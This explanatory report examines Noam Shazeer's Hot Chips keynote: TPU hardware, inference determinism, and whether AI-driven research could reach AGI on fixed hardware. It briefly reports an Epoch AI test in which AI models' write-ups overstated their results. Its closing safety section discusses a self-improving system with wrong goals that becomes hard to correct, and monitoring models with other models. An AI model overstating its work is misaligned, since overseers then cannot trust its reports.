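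Thinking Machines found that such differences arise when inference software groups requests from different users. The software adds numbers in a different order for groups of different sizes, so the answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the system. Many engineers instead blame the differences on processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

When Thinking Machines kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, this change raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version. By Shazeer's reported standard, a slowdown of about two times is well worth accepting. The change needed no new chip, which suggests that part of what he asked of hardware designers is a job for programmers.

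### What Google built

Google designed Ironwood for both training and inference. In April 2026 it announced separate chips for its eighth generation, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, PFLOPs per second | 4.6 (8-bit) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 10.1 (4-bit) |
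| HBM capacity | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth, per second | 7.3 TB | 6.5 TB | 8.6 TB |
| Main on-chip memory | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Most chips in one pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |

The speeds are not directly comparable, and most of the apparent gain comes from lower precision. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of TPU 8t's matrix units, so at 8 bits the chip would reach about 6.3 PFLOPs per second, 37% more than Ironwood.

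Google's new training chip, TPU 8t, has about a tenth less memory bandwidth than Ironwood, even though memory bandwidth was on Shazeer's list, but twice the bandwidth in the links between chips. TPU 8i has less computing power than TPU 8t but about 64% more memory bandwidth per unit of computing power. In a talk that ServeTheHome covered in *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's speakers explained that inference needs more HBM bandwidth per unit of computation, and that unused circuits take up chip area and part of the power budget.

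The split between training and inference chips fits Shazeer's claim that each resource helps, but his slide doesn't show how much of one resource a designer should give up for another. A chip has limited area and power, so more of one often means less of another, and the right balance depends on whether the chip is for training or inference. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads, but that specialising makes them more efficient.

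Google's later TPU 8i Max is closer to "more of everything", with twice the arithmetic, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of TPU 8i. Google achieved this by putting two chips in one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Vahdat (2026) announced TPU 8i Max and TPU 8tx on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still lists all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

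The keynote probably had little influence on these designs. Vahdat explains that Google foresaw the demand for inference "several years ago", because hardware takes so long to develop. The eighth generation was a joint project with Google DeepMind, where Shazeer helped lead Gemini, so he may have made similar requests inside the company long before he made them in public.

### Latency and power

The list covers network bandwidth but omits latency, the delay before a message arrives. This omission surprised a reader who commented on ServeTheHome's article. Latency matters most when chips exchange many small messages and can't continue until those messages arrive.

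In the example with eight Ironwood chips, the system runs 584 steps a second, so each step takes 1.7 milliseconds. If the model has 100 layers and the chips must combine results twice in each layer, a delay of 5 microseconds per exchange adds 1 millisecond to each step. That lowers the speed to about 370 steps a second, however much bandwidth the network has.

Google addressed this in TPU 8i with a new network layout called Boardfly. Its training chips are connected in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, which suits exchanges between neighbours like those in Mesh-TensorFlow. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message to the farthest chip takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly needs at most seven for the same number of chips. This particularly helps mixtures of experts, where a token may need an expert on any chip. Gupta and Mugazambi say Boardfly improves latency by up to 50% for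 communication-heavy work.

Predictable timing also matters in training, which can run only as fast as its slowest chip. Semiconductor Engineering describes a Google system called Firefly that synchronises clocks across a data centre to within 10 nanoseconds.

Power is also missing from the slide. A full pod of Ironwood chips uses about 10 megawatts, a little over a kilowatt per chip, according to ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). Large training runs can make a site's power use swing by megawatts within seconds or milliseconds, and Google added hardware and software to smooth the swings.

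Vahdat calls power "a binding constraint" in today's data centres. If a company can't get more electricity, a cheaper chip helps little unless it also does more work per watt. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy reported that Ironwood delivers twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, and Google advertises up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt for its successors.

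## Did he think AGI needs better chips, and how was the talk received?

During the Q&A, someone asked Shazeer whether AI developers could still reach AGI if hardware stopped improving that day. According to the 36Kr article, he said yes, because AI would speed up work on its own software and design, but he added that better hardware would still help.

A remark Shazeer made six months earlier makes this account more believable. In Patel's February interview, Dean hoped for models that could correctly complete tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps 90% of the time, up from the five to ten steps that models could handle then. Shazeer replied, "We don't need new hardware for that, but we'll take it."

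The other accounts of the exchange add little. Mashdigi's *The co-leader of Google's Gemini project, who once believed AI had "consciousness"* follows the 36Kr version so closely that it probably draws on it. The attendee's notes in *Hot Chips* are more cautious: they call "progress toward AGI" feasible without new hardware, but do not say that AGI would arrive.

### What would have to stop?

"If hardware stopped improving" could mean two things. Chip designs could freeze while factories keep making today's chips and companies keep buying them. A company that doubled its stock every year would then have 32 times as much computing power after five years. Or the total stock of chips could freeze, and every further gain would have to come from using the existing chips better.

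The question as reported is about improvement, so it seems to mean that chip designs stop getting better, which makes Shazeer's yes a fairly modest claim. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing much faster than the speed of Google's individual chips, so much of the growth seems to come from making more chips. That could continue for some time with old designs, but it would become expensive because without more efficient chips, twice the computing takes twice the electricity.

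Shazeer's reported reason was about software, and it would apply even if nobody could get another chip. That is a much stronger claim.

### How AI might speed up its own development

Shazeer had described the mechanism in the February interview. He said that most research ideas fail, and that even an idea a brilliant researcher feels sure about has about a 2% chance of working. At those odds, 100 independent ideas would give an 87% chance of at least one success, and automated researchers could try thousands or millions. He also thought a leading lab had plenty of computing power for this, perhaps a million times what it took to train the original transformer. If so, the lab could run a great many experiments of that size even if its stock of chips never changed.

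Dean suggested testing 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale and scaling up only the promising ones. The small tests would use as much computing as 100 full-size experiments. He wanted researchers to guide the search lightly instead of managing each experiment, and he thought this might make this part of their work 100 times faster. Dean also credits better methods with at least half of the improvement between Gemini generations, so faster research could make up for a good deal of missing hardware.

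Patel asked whether this could lead to an explosion of capabilities, with AI improving faster and faster, and Shazeer replied, "Quite possibly."

Whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of a lab's software takes a year and lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes under seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

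i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, a summary of a Google DeepMind report on the route from AGI to superintelligence, describes both outcomes. Growth could run away, or it could flatten into an S-curve once experiments, chip manufacturing or the economy can't keep pace. Shazeer's answer doesn't require the runaway case. Slowing progress could still reach AGI if today's systems are already close enough.

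### Where hardware still matters

The main obstacle, Shazeer told Patel, is that "the one thing that doesn't speed up is experiments at the largest scale." A lab can do only one full-size run at a time, and then its best people have to work out why the result was good or bad. Dean said that more and better hardware was a good solution to that problem, and Shazeer answered, "Yes, we're counting on you."

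For example, if a new model takes a year to develop, including four months for the final training run, doing everything else 100 times faster would cut the total to just over four months. Development would then be about three times as fast, and speeding up the other work even more could not raise that above three. Better software could shorten the final run too, but so far labs have mostly used such savings to train stronger models.

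Small experiments also don't always predict the results of large ones. When Patel asked how often improvements that work separately fail to work together, Shazeer said about half the time. An automated search could produce many promising ideas, but researchers might still have to wait for chips to test which ones work at full scale.

The history of the field gives another reason for doubt. Dean wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks across 32 processors, and thought that would be enough to train really good ones. The networks actually needed about a million times more computing power before they worked on real problems. The idea was sound, but the hardware took nearly twenty years to become powerful enough.

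Shazeer's own explanation of deep learning's success also starts with chips: "It feels like the algorithms are following the hardware." Chips became very fast at arithmetic, while moving data stayed comparatively slow. Matrix multiplication suits such chips because multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications but involves only three million numbers, including the result. If chips stopped changing, researchers would lose a source of new opportunities, though they may be far from using up those that current chips offer.

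### What happened in 2026

Google's experience is the closest thing to a test. In early 2025, Dean told Patel that AI was generating about 25% of the characters in the company's new code. By October 2026, it was writing most of Google's production code. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

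This result fits the idea that writing code was never the slowest part of the work. But it doesn't show what full automation would do, because people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much less demanding standard than AI doing the research alone. Both statements can be true if AI now does a lot of useful work and the pace of progress has stayed about the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have seen something newer than the October data, but the October report is better evidence because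 it rests on measurements.

Epoch AI tested the inventive part of research more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but the method was not new to them. This was one task, and models have been improving quickly, so the test shows only that AI could not yet dependably invent training methods.

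AI capabilities have kept rising. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, had been gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The index isn't enough to answer the question put to Shazeer, because chips were also getting better and more numerous the whole time.

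People inside the labs don't agree on how much progress is likely to accelerate. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has reprinted a statement signed by staff of the major Western labs, including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

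### What commentators made of the talk

The English-language trade press mostly wrote about Shazeer's hardware list and paid little attention to his answer about AGI. The writer for ServeTheHome, a site for people who buy and run servers, enjoyed Shazeer's passion for language modelling but thought his message amounted to "bigger faster everything in clusters". He compared it with the site's own saying, "more cores more better", and said it was probably good for Google and several other companies.

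One of those readers saw two camps emerging, one expecting the current approach to reach superintelligence as hardware improves and the other expecting it never to get past "hallucinating chatbots". The reader had no idea which was right, and thought better models and training methods might change the outcome. Benchmark results since then have counted against the second camp. Another reader disputed the complaint about diminishing returns, noting that the newest models are far better than early ones and that the cost of a given level of performance is falling very fast. This reader argued that total spending still rises because developers always want a bigger improvement.

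Semiconductor Engineering's columnist, writing for the chip industry, used the slide as the starting point for an investment case. The column uses Shazeer's entries as section headings and describes products that could supply each one. It calls the boom "the gold rush of our lifetimes" and quotes Jensen Huang's forecast of $3 trillion to $4 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells much of that infrastructure.

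The column goes well beyond Shazeer's slides. A model can benefit from more chips without earning enough to pay for them. The columnist offers some evidence of demand, such as OpenAI's annual revenue doubling to more than $10 billion in the first half of 2025, but also mentions a report that over 90% of AI experiments at big businesses fail, and attributes this to a learning curve.

In Taiwan, mashdigi put "Computing power is the key" in its headline and promised the next steps towards AGI. The article ends with Shazeer saying that AGI doesn't depend on better hardware. These claims are compatible, because computing power can be the most useful resource even if new chips aren't indispensable, but the headline doesn't mention his point about hardware.

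The harshest verdict came from the investor who writes as Irrational Analysis. He put both 2025 keynotes, Shazeer's and one by Atsuyoshi Koike, who runs the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, under the heading "Useless Keynotes" and called them "a complete waste of time". He had planned to pick the talks apart but decided against it because both speakers seemed very nice. His financial interest doesn't explain the verdict, since he is heavily invested in semiconductors and Shazeer was asking for more chips. He may have wanted more data, as he repeatedly complains about poorly labeled charts and missing performance data in other presentations.

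Some people at the conference passed over the talk. In neXt Curve's *Silicon Futures for August 2025* (2025), three chip analysts reviewed the event at length, praised the Rapidus factory and never mentioned Shazeer. Two of them said the conference had been less about graphics chips than about everything around them, especially memory and networking. Memory and networking were both on Shazeer's list, so that part of his advice may have struck specialists as obvious.

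### Was the 2024 keynote better?

Irrational Analysis preferred the previous year's keynote by Trevor Cai of OpenAI, which he found "very informative, educational, and technical". Cai's *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure* (2024) made the same basic argument as Shazeer's talk, that more computing produces better models, but its slides include curves for prediction error and coding ability from OpenAI's work on GPT-4. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure* (2024), the results improved with each doubling of computing over a ten-thousandfold range.

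Cai also argued that the growth would last. One slide, titled "Sometimes lines really do go up", compared the actual growth of solar power with years of official forecasts that it would level off. This is a weak argument by itself, since other trends do level off, but Cai relied much more on the measured curves.

The second half of the 2024 talk covered problems in very large clusters. Cai said that failures in the optical parts alone were, on average, only minutes apart. This can happen even with reliable parts, since among a million parts that last 50 years on average, one fails about every 26 minutes. In training, one such failure can stop thousands of chips.

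Cai asked designers to limit the disruption failures cause and keep them from spreading. Software should handle a failed data transfer as an ordinary error if possible, because restarting the program is more disruptive, rebooting the machine is worse, and sending hardware back for repair is worst. A fault in one network port shouldn't affect neighbouring ports, and a chip with some bad memory should switch off that part and keep running. He also wanted faster power measurements to help manage the swings in power use during training. On his closing slide, he described performance as "only one of many requirements".

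A chip designer could learn more from this than from Shazeer's hardware list, which gives no measurements or priorities. The complaint about thin content is fair for the list but less fair for the talk as a whole. The tutorial on splitting a model shows exactly when chips have to exchange data, and the 2018 calculation let the audience check his reasoning, though both were seven years old. Shazeer's most specific advice to designers, on wider accumulators and on how much speed would justify giving up determinism, reportedly came during the questions, so anyone judging by the slides alone would miss it.

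Google had disappointed hardware enthusiasts at Hot Chips before. The Next Platform (2023) called that year's opening keynote by Dean and Vahdat "a bit of a disappointment" for people hoping to learn about a new TPU. Such keynotes may disappoint partly because they discuss AI in general, while the rest of the programme is full of detailed talks about chips.

### Safety

Shazeer's slides contain nothing on safety or regulation, and no AI safety writer is known to have responded to the keynote. The omission is unsurprising in a hardware talk, but it matters more in his answer about AGI, because he was relying on AI to improve AI, and Patel had pressed him on the dangers of that in February.

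Patel worried that a fast feedback loop could start from a system with the wrong goals and end with millions of copies of a highly capable programmer, which would be much harder to correct than an ordinary bad release. Shazeer agreed that developers must be more careful as systems become more powerful. He expected much of the solution to come from language models checking other models' output, since analysing text seems easier than generating it. Patel objected that AI would eventually write much of the code for the checkers too. Dean answered that a person should still decide which of the AI's discoveries go into the main system.

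That safeguard slows the process, because human approval of each important change is another step that adding automated researchers can't speed up. The lab staff whose statement Clark reprinted want governments to be able to slow the process deliberately, and they ask the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so.
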